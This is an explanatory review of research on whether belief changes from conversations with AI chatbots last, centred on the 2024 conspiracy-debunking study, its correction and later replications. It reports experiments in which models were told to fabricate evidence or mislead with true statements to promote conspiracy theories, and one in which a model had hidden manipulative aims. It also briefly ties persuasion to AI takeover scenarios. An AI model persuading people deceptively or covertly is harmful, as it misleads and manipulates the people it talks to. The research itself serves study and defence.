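# How long beliefs changed by conversations with AI stay changed

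## What lasting belief change means and how studies measure it

AI persuasion is durable to the extent that people who change their minds during a conversation with an AI system still hold the new view days, weeks or months later. Since 2024, psychologists and political scientists have run experiments in which they instruct a large language model, the type of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to argue for a view while chatting with a participant for a few minutes about a conspiracy theory, a vaccine, climate change or a political candidate. These experiments have shown that such chats can shift beliefs. How much of the shift lasts is less settled, partly because researchers use the word "durable" for very different results.

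### A typical experiment

Later work, including the recent *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026), has followed a pattern set by *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). For the 2026 paper, the researchers asked US adults what they thought had happened when a gunman killed the American political activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, about a week after the killing. Participants wrote down their answers, a language model summarized each one, and each participant rated their confidence in their summary from 0 to 100. The main analysis covers the 1,042 people whose answers contained, or might have contained, a conspiracy theory.

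Participants were then randomly assigned to one of three groups. Half had a persuasive dialogue, a text conversation of at least five rounds in which Google's Gemini Pro 2.5 was instructed to use evidence to talk them out of the theory. A quarter had a control conversation of at least five rounds with the same model about whether cats or dogs make better companions. The remaining quarter read a fact-checked list of what journalists had established about the killing. Everyone then rated the same summary again.

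Studies include the cats-and-dogs control group because people's answers change even without persuasion. People who rate a statement twice within 15 minutes often give two different numbers, and some drift in one direction for reasons unrelated to argument. Because participants are assigned to groups at random, the control group's drift is a fair estimate of how much the persuaded group would have changed without the persuasion. Researchers subtract this drift to get the immediate effect, which is the difference between the groups minutes after the conversation, usually adjusted statistically to compare people who started at the same level.

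Researchers then recontact the same people for a later survey, without trying to persuade them again in between. Recontact results need more careful interpretation than immediate ones because some participants never come back (attrition) and some may shade their answers to please the researchers (a demand effect). What the results show also depends on the questions. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, asked their American participants the same question about Kamala Harris and Donald Trump again more than a month after the chat. Costello, Rabb and colleagues asked about a different event, a shooting at a church in Michigan, and about general conspiracy claims. Their follow-up therefore measures whether scepticism spread to other beliefs, but not whether people still doubted the theory they had discussed.

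### Points, percent and retention

A fall from 80 to 64 on the 0–100 scale is a fall of 16 percentage points, or 20 percent of the starting value. The data archive for the 2024 conspiracy study, Costello, Pennycook and Rand's *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, gives the reduction as about 20 percent. A fall from 50 to 40 is also 20 percent, but only 10 points, so readers need to know where participants started to compare one study's percentage with another's points.

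Retention is the effect at recontact divided by the immediate effect. If the group that chatted with the AI ends the first session 10 points below the control group and is 4 points below it a month later, retention is 4 divided by 10, or 40 percent, and decay is the other 60 percent. Ideally, both figures should come from the same people. If the people the chat barely moved skip the later survey, the 4-point effect comes from a more persuadable group than the 10-point effect, and the ratio overstates retention.

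*General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports this ratio for a dialogue meant to make people readier to accept that they might be wrong. After 14 days the ratio was 1.02, meaning the whole effect remained. The effect was 0.187 scale units at both times, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the change between them ran from roughly −0.09 to +0.09, so the data are compatible with both no decay and the loss of nearly half the effect.

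Retention is a ratio of gaps between two groups, so a change in either group can lower it. In the example, the persuaded group is at 60 and the control group at 70. The gap falls from 10 to 4 if the persuaded group drifts back up to 66, but also if it stays at 60 while the control group drops to 64, perhaps because the news has turned against the theory. Retention is 40 percent in both cases, yet in the second the persuaded group has not moved back toward the old belief. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) proposes splitting any change in the gap into the movement of each group. It applies this to an experiment on misconceptions that measured beliefs straight after the conversation, at 10 days and at two months. A second follow-up also helps show whether an effect has levelled off or is still fading toward zero, which a single follow-up showing 40 percent retention cannot do.

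### Two ways to estimate persistence

Write t0 for the rating before the conversation, t1 for the rating just after it, and t2 for the rating at recontact. The direct method compares the groups again at the later date:

t2 = a + d × group + c × t0

Here "group" is 1 for people who had the persuasive dialogue and 0 for people who did not, and d is the effect that remains. Dividing d by the immediate effect gives retention. People were assigned to the groups at random, so d estimates the treatment effect, the change the conversation caused. This assumes that the people who return for the follow-up from one group are similar to those who return from the other.

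This method needs many participants because the effect is smaller at recontact, while individual ratings vary as much as they did on the first day. The required number is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so detecting a 4-point effect as reliably as a 10-point one takes about six times as many participants. Lin and colleagues simulated 400 combinations of effect size, sample size and decay in which some of the effect always persisted. The immediate effect was statistically significant in 83 percent of the combinations, and the group comparison at recontact was significant in 41 percent. A non-significant difference a month later is therefore weak evidence that an effect has gone.

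Their alternative is the persistence coefficient, which drops the groups and follows individuals:

t2 − t0 = a + p × (t1 − t0) + c × t0

The left side of the equation is how far a person moved between the start and the recontact, and the equation relates this to how far the same person moved during the conversation. If everyone keeps all of their immediate change, p is 1, and if none of it remains, p is 0. In the simulations, the average estimate of p matched the true rate of persistence, and it was significant in 85 percent of the combinations. The method is this sensitive because it uses differences between individuals, some of whom moved 30 points and some not at all, while the group comparison uses only averages.

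The equation does not include a term for group. The coefficient p therefore describes what happens to rating changes from any cause, in both the control group and the persuaded group, and random assignment does not protect it from confounding. Costello, Rabb and colleagues, who present both methods, state that p is not a treatment effect. Interpreting it as a measure of how well persuasion lasts requires assuming that no unmeasured factor pushes t1 and t2 in the same direction once t0 is held fixed. They and Lin and colleagues think such a factor is unlikely, because only minutes separate t0 from t1, while t2 comes a month or more later. Costello, Rabb and colleagues still call their own persistence results only suggestive.

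Noise in the first rating could be such a factor, and it needs no time to pass. Someone whose settled view is 70 might set the slider at 75 the first time, then give 70 after the conversation and 70 again a month later. Her ratings would show a 5-point drop that lasted in full, though nobody persuaded her of anything. Holding t0 fixed does not solve this. If three ratings of an unchanged belief each correlate at 0.8 with one another, the equation gives a p of 0.44 (0.8 divided by 1.8). Lin and colleagues' simulations would not reveal the problem, because in them every change between t0 and t1 is real. The distortion shrinks as real changes grow relative to the noise, so the coefficient is not worthless. But a modest positive p, by itself, is consistent with either some persistence or none.

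The control group provides a partial check. In the follow-up to the Kirk experiment, p for general conspiracy beliefs was about 0.19 among people who had the persuasive dialogue and 0.20 among those who did not, although the second figure is very imprecise. Costello, Rabb and colleagues expected the two values to be similar because they think a change of mind should persist to a similar degree whatever caused it, but noise would produce much the same pattern.

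Where a study reports both estimates, it makes sense to read them together. For candidate preference in the American election experiment, Lin and colleagues found a persistence coefficient of 0.34. The group comparison put the remaining effect at 26 percent of the original, but this estimate was not statistically distinguishable from zero. It is somewhat reassuring that the two figures are close, but the headline result that about a third of the effect survived comes from the persistence coefficient, which random assignment does not protect from bias. In the Kirk follow-up, the two methods gave different results for the church shooting. The persistence coefficient was positive and significant, but assignment to the dialogue made no detectable difference.

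### What "durable" can mean

Most of these papers call a change durable if a later survey can still detect it, meaning that the persuaded group still answers differently, on average, from the control group. The effect may have shrunk considerably by then. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) calls changes in political attitudes durable because 36 to 42 percent of the immediate effect remained after one month. The humility study uses the same word for an effect that was 1.02 times its immediate size at follow-up.

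Durability can also mean that a belief survives counter-argument. To test this, researchers would have to persuade people, show a random half of them a good case for the other side, and then measure everyone's beliefs again. The standard design doesn't include the counter-argument. Participants meet opposing views in ordinary life between the two surveys, some more than others, but nobody records which views or how many. A belief that lasts until the second survey could therefore still change when the person hears a strong counter-argument.

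People can move a rating on a slider without giving anything up, so studies need to measure behaviour separately. In the peer review file for Lin and colleagues' *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), a referee observed that the study had shown persistence over a month but had not directly assessed real behaviour such as turnout or donations. Asking people what they intend to do doesn't solve this, since a stated intention is also a survey answer. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) measured donations of real money. After talking to either an AI model or a professional fundraiser, participants chose how much of a £1 study bonus to give to the charity Save the Children, and about four and a half months later they faced a new donation decision. By then, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on what people gave.

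The same experiment shows why a lasting act differs from a lasting attitude. The pennies participants gave away on the first day were gone, whatever they thought four and a half months later. A vote can't be undone once the polls have closed, and neither can a vaccination. With a repeated choice, such as a monthly donation, a person who drifts back to the old view can stop. With a single irreversible act, only the belief held while acting affects the outcome, even if the belief change has completely faded a week later.

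Many persuasion experiments end minutes after the conversation, so they provide no evidence of how long a changed attitude lasts. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 people in the United States and Britain asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for everyday advice, on matters such as loneliness or whether to start investing. In some conditions the model had a hidden aim, such as making the user more dependent on it or selling something. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure whether the shifts lasted for hours, days or weeks, and that they cannot say whether they saw lasting revision or "transient compliance".

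These distinctions matter to one of the larger worries about AI, a takeover in which one or more AI systems gain control over important decisions against the will of the people affected, who cannot reverse it. Persuasion is one conceivable means of takeover. The persuasion threshold is the level of persuasive ability that would materially contribute to a takeover or another severe harm, and it depends partly on how long the persuasion needs to last. If an AI system needed millions of people to keep supporting it for years, a shift that mostly fades within a month might be of little use unless the system could keep renewing it. If it needed one engineer to hand over a password or one official to sign an order, agreement that lasted an afternoon could be enough, and a survey a month later would not measure the relevant effect.

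## The 2024 conspiracy experiment, its two-month follow-up and its correction

In September 2024, Costello and colleagues reported in *Science* that people's belief in a conspiracy theory fell by about 20 percent after a short chat with an AI model, and that the drop was just as large two months later. In 2026, the same researchers told the journal that they had found inconsistencies in how they screened participants, and *Science* published a warning to readers while it checked their corrected results. The immediate effect appeared in two studies, but the two-month result comes only from participants in one of them who returned for the follow-up, so there is less evidence to support it if the original numbers change.

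### How the conversations worked

Costello and colleagues recruited American adults from an online survey panel in January 2024 for Study 1 and in February and March for Study 2. Participants in Study 1 first rated 15 well-known conspiracy theories, such as the claim that the moon landings never happened. They then described, in their own words, a conspiracy theory they found credible and the evidence or events that had led them to it. The assassination of John F. Kennedy was the most common subject. GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's newest model at the time, condensed each participant's answer into a one-sentence assertion without labelling it a conspiracy theory. Participants rated that sentence before and after the conversation, on a scale from 0 (definitely false) through 50 (uncertain) to 100 (definitely true).

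The researchers excluded from the analysis people who named no theory, people whose answer GPT-4 Turbo did not classify as conspiratorial, people who rated their own theory below 50, and people who said that the model had summarized them wrongly. Exclusions based only on answers given before random assignment cannot make one group differ systematically from the other, but they do determine whom the result describes. The researchers later found inconsistencies in the screening.

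In Study 1, about 60 percent of the remaining participants had a persuasive dialogue. The model received each person's theory, rating and written reasons, and an instruction to "very effectively persuade" them to stop believing the theory. The written reasons served as the opening message of the chat. The three-round conversation lasted 8.4 minutes on average, and the model's replies were often hundreds of words long. Participants knew they were talking to an AI. The other 40 percent had a control conversation of the same length about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether cats are better than dogs.

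The model mostly argued from evidence. *Kako razbiti teorije zarote*, a Slovenian edition of Costello, Pennycook and Rand's article for MIT Technology Review, gives the example of people who think jet fuel burns too cool to have brought down the World Trade Center. The chatbot agrees that jet fuel does not melt steel, then points out that it burns hot enough to reduce the steel's strength by more than half, which is enough to cause a collapse. The researchers hired a professional fact-checker, who checked 128 of the model's claims from a sample of conversations and rated 127 true and one misleading.

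### How far beliefs fell

Study 2 repeated the procedure with small changes. Costello and colleagues left out the list of 15 theories, in case it had put ideas into people's heads, and disabled pasting so that participants could not easily have another chatbot write their answers. The 2024 manuscript gives these results:

| | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average belief beforehand, persuaded group | 83.6 | 80.7 |
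| Immediate effect in points (95% interval) | 16.8 (13.8 to 19.7) | 12.3 (10.1 to 14.7) |
| Fall in the persuaded group | 21.4% | 19.4% |
| Fall in the control group | 1.0% | 2.9% |
| Recontact | 10 days and 2 months | none |

The headline figure of 20 percent is the fall in belief in the persuaded group alone. Subtracting the control group's change and dividing by the starting belief still gives an immediate effect of about 20 percent in Study 1, but only about 15 percent in Study 2. The researchers measured persistence in Study 1, which had the larger initial effect, so nobody knows whether the 12-point effect in Study 2 would have lasted equally well. A supplementary test on a panel of less attentive respondents found a fall of 11 points, but it had no control group.

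The effect was smallest among people who called their theory extremely important to their view of the world, at 5.8 points, with an interval from 0.3 to 11.4. Participants who trusted AI or public institutions more changed their minds more.

Some participants may have lowered their ratings to please the researchers (a demand effect), but Study 2 provides some evidence against this. In that study, GPT-4 Turbo also graded how plausible each theory was. The dialogue reduced belief in the most implausible theories by 16.3 points, but belief in fairly plausible ones by only 5.5 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Participants who simply wanted to please the researchers would presumably have lowered their ratings in both cases. The evidence is not decisive, because the model may also have argued less forcefully against the more plausible theories.

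### Ten days and two months later

Costello and colleagues twice asked the Study 1 participants to rate the same theory again. After 10 days, 631 people responded. After two months, 565 did, but the manuscript includes only the 529 who had also completed the 10-day survey. That is about 32 percent fewer than the 774 people in the original analysis, and the loss was nearly the same in the persuaded and control groups.

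To test whether the effect faded, the researchers compared the persuaded group's ratings at each recontact with its ratings straight after the conversation. They used a mixed-effects model, a regression that allows each participant to have their own typical level of belief. At two months the difference was 0.03 points, with a 95 percent interval from −2.24 to 2.31. At 10 days the reported difference was 0.63 points, but the printed interval, −2.72 to 1.46, is centered on −0.63, so one of the signs must be wrong. Neither difference was statistically significant.

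Taken at face value, the two-month result rules out large decay, because its interval is narrow. The persuaded group's belief had dropped by about 18 points during the first session. A rebound of 2.3 points, the most that the interval allows, would undo about 13 percent of that drop, far less than the decay of around 60 percent that the political persuasion experiments found after a month.

The comparison is incomplete because it leaves out the control group. Everyone in the study had rated their theory at 50 or above on the first day. Some of them would have believed it more than usual that day, and such people tend to give lower ratings the next time, whatever happens in between, an effect called regression to the mean. If the control group's ratings had drifted down over the two months, the treatment effect would have shrunk without this comparison showing it. During the first session,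 the drift was only about one point. Costello and colleagues also compared the two groups at each recontact for this reason, but the "no decay" result in their main text is the comparison within the persuaded group.

Attrition is the other weak point. In the persuaded group, people who returned for the follow-up had started with about the same level of belief as those who did not. This is partly reassuring, but the test did not compare how much the beliefs of returners and dropouts had changed, which matters more for judging whether the change lasted. The mixed-effects model helps somewhat because it also uses the first-day ratings of people who later dropped out.

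Costello and colleagues also ran a harsher check, assuming that everyone missing from the follow-up had gone all the way back to their original belief. The effect was then 12.7 points, with an interval from 9.5 to 15.9. But they put the missing share at 14 percent, which is close to the loss at 10 days and less than half the 32 percent lost at two months. By a rough calculation, if the 68 percent who returned at two months kept the full 16.8 points and the rest kept nothing, the average effect would be 11.4 points, or 68 percent of the full effect. Dropout alone is therefore unlikely to explain the result.

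The researchers explain why the change lasted by appealing to the elaboration likelihood model, a theory that people keep a new attitude for longer if they adopted it by thinking through the arguments than if they responded to something superficial, such as the speaker's manner. They take the persistence as one sign that participants had thought the arguments through, which is partly circular because the persistence is also what they want to explain. Their other evidence is that GPT-4 Turbo labeled 83 percent of the conversations as making extensive use of evidence-based alternative explanations. They caution that they did not systematically check those labels. The experiment also did not compare a chatbot that used evidence with one that relied on charm.

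### Other conspiracies and intentions

The conversations also affected theories that nobody had discussed. In Study 1, the researchers averaged each participant's ratings of 15 listed theories, leaving out any that matched the participant's own. The persuaded group's average fell by 3.1 points straight after the conversation, while the control group's rose by 1.6. Two months later, the persuaded group's average was still 2.5 points below its starting level, about 80 percent of the initial fall.

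Many participants had never believed most of these theories, so their belief could not fall much. Among the theories that a participant had rated above 50 at the start, belief fell by 9.4 points in the persuaded group and by 3.3 in the control group. The control group's drop reflects regression to the mean, since nobody had argued with that group about conspiracies. The gap between the groups was about 6.1 points at first and 5.3 two months later (interval 2.3 to 8.4), which means about 88 percent of the effect remained.

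This comparison between randomly assigned groups at two months is the best evidence in the main text for addressing the concern about the missing control group. Most of the effect remained. However, the comparison measures side effects on belief in other theories, and the interval is wide enough that more than half of the original gap could have disappeared.

Costello and colleagues measured intentions only in Study 2, which had no follow-up, so there is no evidence about how long changes in intentions lasted. Right after the conversation, people in the persuaded group were more willing to ignore or unfollow social media accounts that promoted their theory (by 0.39 standard deviations) and to ignore or argue with people who believed it (by 0.42). Their willingness to join a protest in support of the theory fell slightly, but the change was not statistically significant, and few had wanted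 to protest in the first place.

The researchers also tried to measure something closer to behaviour by having GPT-4 Turbo write a petition against each participant's theory and asking the participant whether they wanted to sign it. Many of the petitions did not oppose the theory. Someone who thought the government was hiding aliens, for example, received a petition for more openness about aliens. When other people rated 404 petitions, a majority of raters judged only 199 to be clearly opposed to the theory, and the researchers discarded the measure.

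### Whether most participants still believed

Robbie Sutton, a social psychologist at the University of Kent, and others have objected that most participants still believed their theory after talking to the AI. The results of Study 1 support this objection. Only 27.4 percent of the persuaded group ended below the midpoint of the scale, and the group's average fell from about 84 to about 66, which is between "uncertain" and "probably true".

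In their article for the general public, Costello and colleagues present the same result as good news. They report that about a quarter of participants no longer believed their theory after eight minutes of conversation, and that the level of doubt was the same two months later. Only 2.4 percent of the control group ended below the midpoint, so the dialogue accounts for the change in about 25 of every 100 people. They also argue that even a partial change was more than the field expected, because many psychologists had thought committed believers were almost impossible to move with facts.

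Costello and colleagues support this in their *Science* paper by comparing their results with earlier attempts to reduce conspiracy beliefs. A review put the average effect of those attempts at 0.16 standard deviations, whereas theirs was 1.15 in Study 1 and 0.79 in Study 2. The contrast is real but somewhat inflated. A standardized effect is the change in points divided by the spread of people's starting beliefs, and excluding everyone who started below 50 makes that spread smaller. The same change in points would give a smaller standardized effect in a sample that included sceptics. They also acknowledge that much of the earlier work had a different aim, such as making people more resistant to conspiracy theories in general.

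Counting the people below the midpoint can mislead, whichever side uses the count. It includes someone who moves from 52 to 48, who has hardly rejected the theory, and misses someone who moves from 95 to 55. The averages describe the change better, and they support a modest reading of what lasted. Two months later, most participants still leaned towards their theory but were less confident in it. This loss of confidence could matter a great deal for whether they pass the theory on to a friend, and much less for anything that requires them to give it up.

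### The expression of concern and the correction

In February 2026 the paper won the Newcomb Cleveland Prize of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which publishes *Science*, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. The researchers then learned that the public dataset did not reproduce some of the values in the article. They looked into the problem and reported their findings to the journal. About a month later *Science* issued an editorial expression of concern, a notice that warns readers of a possible problem while the journal investigates. Sina's *Science发文关切，数据出错但结论没变* (2026), a Chinese news report, covered the notice on 13 June.

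Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the publisher's summary of the notice, says that the analysis code had not applied the screening criteria as the article described, and that a code-merging error had added extra rows to the published dataset. The researchers sent *Science* a corrected analysis, redone from the raw data. They said its results matched the original in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. Costello told Retraction Watch that none of the findings or conclusions would change.

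Inconsistent screening changes who is in the sample, so it can change any estimate. Spliced rows in a public file mainly make the results harder to reproduce, unless the same rows also entered the original analysis. A persistence estimate is more vulnerable to merging errors than an immediate effect, because it depends on matching each person's first-day answers with surveys from 10 days and two months later. Phelan does not specify which merge went wrong.

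Careful readers could have spotted some of the screening problems from the numbers in the 2024 manuscript. It reports that 1,190 people began Study 1 and lists how many the researchers lost or excluded at each step. Subtracting those numbers leaves 753 people, not the 774 reported. For Study 2, the manuscript reports 1,553 participants, but its gender breakdown adds up to 1,407.

On 29 September 2026, Costello and colleagues added a corrected dataset to the paper's public record in the Dryad archive. They now count 748 people in Study 1 and 1,346 in Study 2 after screening. Of these 2,094 people, 2,044 rated their theory both before and after the conversation.

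| | 2024 manuscript | September 2026 data record |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1 sample | 774 | 748 |
| Study 2 sample | 1,553 | 1,346 |
| Total given in the abstract | 2,190 | 2,044 |
| Fall in belief given in the abstract | about 20% | about 20% |
| Two-month result given in the abstract | effect remained | effect remained |

The corrected abstract repeats the original claim about persistence without giving a number. The detailed list of corrections, the replacement supplementary materials and the model results are in a separate package on Zenodo, another public archive. The two-month difference of 0.03 points and the interval around it are therefore the original, uncorrected estimates. According to the Dryad record, the correction "retains the original follow-up restrictions for persistence", so the researchers have not changed which returning participants count. The dataset also has columns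 for both recontacts in Study 1, so outsiders can check the persistence result.

The correction reduced Study 1 by a net 26 people, from 774 to 748, or about 3 percent. If it only removed people, those 26 would have had to differ from everyone else by about 30 points on average to shift the overall mean by one point. The net figure may hide larger changes, with some people leaving the sample and others entering it. The original follow-up analysis may also have mixed two versions of the sample. The manuscript gives the 10-day dropout as about 16 percent in both groups, but 631 returners out of 774 would be a loss of 18 percent, while 631 out of the corrected 748 is a loss of 15.6 percent. A small change in the persistence estimate would be unsurprising, but a large drop would require much bigger errors than these counts suggest.

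Evidence from outside this dataset also supports the immediate effect. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the paper's results in two independent experiments. The original group has since tested the method on 1,514 more people, according to New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*. It is unclear whether *Science* has closed its expression of concern. The researchers' own September data record describes its tables as final and refers to corrected figures for the article, which suggests that a formal correction is close or already under way, but the journal decides whether to close the concern.

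## Repeat experiments on conspiracy beliefs

Researchers have run more than a dozen further experiments in which a language model discusses a conspiracy theory with someone who finds it at least partly credible. Every team that has published results found that belief can fall during the session, so evidence for the immediate effect no longer comes only from the 2024 dataset. There is much less new evidence on how long the effect lasts, because only three of the experiments seem to have recontacted participants. Members of the original team ran all three, and they asked participants about the discussed theory again in only one of them.

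### Independent tests of the immediate effect

Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) came closest to an independent repetition in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*. They work at Radboud University in the Netherlands and the University of Erfurt in Germany, and had no part in the 2024 paper. They suspected that the 2024 result might not extend to theories that affect people's own lives, since the most popular topic in that study was an assassination more than 60 years ago. They therefore recruited British and American adults with negative views of the COVID-19 vaccine, with a final sample of 554. In the persuasive dialogue, participants discussed a conspiracy theory about the pandemic with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 for three rounds. The control conversation was about the fire department.

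Among people who knew they were talking to an AI, the immediate effect was 7.9 points (95 percent interval 5.4 to 10.4), about half the effect in Study 1 of the 2024 paper and two thirds of the effect in Study 2. After the dialogue, 12 percent of participants were below the midpoint of the scale, compared with fewer than 1 percent in the control group. Other researchers therefore reproduced the effect, but their experiment cannot show whether it was smaller because of the topic, the vaccine-averse sample or the different model. Ballot and colleagues measured belief only before and after the conversation.

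Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch about two experiments at Dartmouth, which would be another check from outside the group. No paper reporting them seems to have appeared, so their size and design are unknown, as is whether he recontacted any participants.

A third independent team, from universities in Hamburg, Louisville and Miami, tested a chatbot that offered no facts (Meyer, Enders and colleagues, 2024, *Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks*). They recruited people who had rated their belief in a conspiracy theory between 6 and 9 on a scale from 0 to 10. The chatbot asked them why they believed it and then what reservations they had. Other participants wrote about their reasons or their reservations without AI. Belief fell in every group, and the chatbot did not reduce it detectably more than the writing tasks did. Writing down reservations also reduced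 belief in ordinary claims, such as that spicy food is good for the metabolism, by about as much.

These are changes from before the task to after it, so some of the fall may be ordinary drift. Still, the result suggests that people who hold a belief with some doubt may lower their rating when anyone gets them to think about it. A small drop after an AI conversation therefore need not mean that the AI persuaded them.

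### What drives the effect

In *Just the facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand, who also wrote the 2024 paper, tested which parts of a debunking conversation with GPT-4 matter. They gave 1,297 people one of eight versions of the conversation. In one version, they told participants that the AI was there to change their minds. In others, they asked participants to debate the AI, kept its replies short, or had it supply facts without otherwise trying to persuade. Belief still fell in these versions, but it did not fall when they instructed the model to persuade people without presenting any counterevidence.

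An expanded version, *Just the Facts* (2026), adds a second experiment with a control group. Average belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9 after the standard dialogue and by 1.4 points in the control group, a difference of 13.1 points (interval 9.7 to 16.5). The researchers also tried replacing the conversation with a single AI message tailored to what the participant had written. Belief still dropped a lot, although the full dialogue may add something. An AI can apparently reduce belief without a back-and-forth, as long as it answers the person's own reasons.

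This supports the first half of the 2024 paper's explanation for its two-month result, that the AI changed minds with evidence. The second half, that people keep attitudes they have reasoned their way into, remains untested. A chatbot without evidence had no immediate effect, so the researchers could not compare whether changes made without evidence fade faster. A test would need two methods that change belief equally on the first day, one through evidence and one through something else, and would need to recontact participants later. The abstract of *Just the facts* mentions no recontact.

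In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) tested whether people gave way because they thought of a machine as neutral, or found it less embarrassing to back down in front of one. They told some of their 955 participants that they were chatting with an AI and others that they were chatting with an "expert", though all were chatting with GPT-4o. The team, which again included all three original authors, found no difference in effect between the labels. Belief fell by about 10 points among the 506 people who had described a conspiracy theory, and by about 5 among the 449 who had described another belief that experts reject, such as a pseudoscientific claim. The study had no control conversation from which to estimate drift, and the researchers measured belief only immediately after the chat.

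By contrast, Ballot and colleagues found an immediate effect of 13.8 points when they told participants that the chatbot was a journalist, a communication student or a trainee social worker, compared with 7.9 points when they labelled it as AI. They suggest that people have grown warier of AI since the earlier study, especially on health.

The difference between the two labels may partly reflect who was excluded. The researchers excluded 87 people in the human-label group who doubted that they were talking to a human, nearly a third of that group by a rough count, and made no matching exclusion from the AI-label group. People who see through a deception may also be harder to persuade. If those 87 had not changed their beliefs at all, including them would have made the average fall under the human label about 9 points, close to the 7 under the AI label. Exclusions can't fully explain the difference,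 since Boissin and colleagues still found no difference when they left out the participants who had detected the AI. Both experiments still count against the idea that the effect depends on people knowing that they are talking to a machine.

### Persuading people that a conspiracy theory is true

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether evidence has to be true to persuade people, in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. The team included the three original authors. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers kept only those who rated it between 25 and 75. A model then argued either for or against the theory. The instructions allowed the model to invent evidence in every experiment except the third. About nine in ten of the theories were rated false in a separate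 fact-check.

| Experiment | Model | Rise after arguing for | Fall after arguing against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (1,092 people) | GPT-4o with safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| 2 (814) | Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| 3 (818) | Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| 4 (1,272, split among four models) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| | Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

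In the first two experiments, the model raised belief in conspiracy theories when arguing for them about as much as it lowered belief when arguing against them. There was no control conversation, but a general drift in belief is unlikely to explain this, because it would have made one effect larger and the other smaller. The average changes were similar, but in Experiment 1, 16 percent of people moved at least 40 points when the model argued against their theory, compared with 7 percent when it argued for it. Arguing for the theory made many people a little more suspicious, while arguing against it led a smaller number to drop it almost entirely.

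When the fourth model in Experiment 4, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, was supposed to promote a theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5 percent of the conversations, and belief fell by 14 points on average.

In Experiment 3, instructing the model to be accurate cut the rise in belief by roughly two thirds and left the debunking effect about the same. Part of this reduction came from the about 15 percent of conversations in which GPT-4o failed to argue for the conspiracy, often because it ended up arguing against it as it laid out the facts. Belief fell by 14 points in those conversations. When the model did argue for the conspiracy as instructed, the rise in belief was still 64 percent as large as in Experiment 2.

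Costello, Pelrine and colleagues attribute this to paltering, misleading someone with statements that are individually true. Even in the first two experiments, belief rose by about 11 points in the quarter of conversations where the chatbot's claims were most accurate. Checking a chatbot's claims one at a time would therefore miss much of the problem.

The truth had a clearer advantage in what people were willing to share. In Experiment 4, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and rated how likely they were to share it. After debunking, the share who would have posted something in favour of the theory fell by 24 percentage points. After Claude or Grok had argued for the theory, it rose by about 9 points, which was not statistically significant. Participants stated these intentions in the same session as the conversation, so they are weak evidence about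 what anyone would post a week later.

### Why reversal is different from decay

The researchers could not ethically leave people believing something false that an AI had just taught them. Everyone who had heard the case for a conspiracy theory therefore read a notice that the AI might have used false information, and confirmed that they understood. They then had another conversation, in which a new instance of GPT-4o received the full transcript and rebutted the false claims. In Experiment 1, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. In Experiment 2, it ended 3.2 points below its starting level.

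This is reversal by counter-argument, which is different from decay. A false belief that ten minutes of evidence would have ended might last for years in someone who never hears a rebuttal, while another might withstand every argument on the day and be half forgotten by the following week. The correction shows that the new beliefs could be reversed by argument. The experiments don't show how long those beliefs would have lasted without it, because everyone who had been misled was corrected and the last rating came at the end of the same session. They also don't show whether the correction itself lasted.

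The conditions were also about as favourable to correction as they could be. The correction came within minutes, addressed the specific falsehoods, and followed an admission that the first chatbot was unreliable. Some people may have lowered their ratings because they had just learned which answer was correct, which would be a demand effect. Someone misled by a chatbot at home might get a partial correction months later from a source they distrust, or no correction at all.

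In Experiment 4, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues gave the same corrective conversation to people who had heard the case against their theory, since the models could invent evidence there too. The debunking effect survived the correction. This is some evidence that beliefs moved toward the truth hold up better than beliefs moved away from it when false support is removed, presumably because true support remains. The result only covers the first day.

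### Antisemitic theories, five weeks later

The most useful repeat experiment for judging how long the changes last is reported in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, who again included Costello, Pennycook and Rand. The Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, published it on its website. In January 2025, the researchers recruited 1,224 Americans who rated at least one antisemitic conspiracy theory above 50. One group had a persuasive dialogue with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and another had a control conversation about working from home. A third group had the control conversation and then read a message saying that an AI had classed their belief as a conspiracy theory and that such theories are dangerous.

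The dialogue's immediate effect was 13.1 points relative to the control conversation and 9.3 points relative to the warning message. The second comparison helps to rule out a demand effect, because the message showed participants what the researchers hoped for but gave them no reason to change their minds. The dialogue had a smaller effect on participants who believed most strongly in antisemitic theories generally. Among the 266 people who began with an unfavourable view of Jews, it also raised ratings of Jews by 7.3 points on a 100-point scale.

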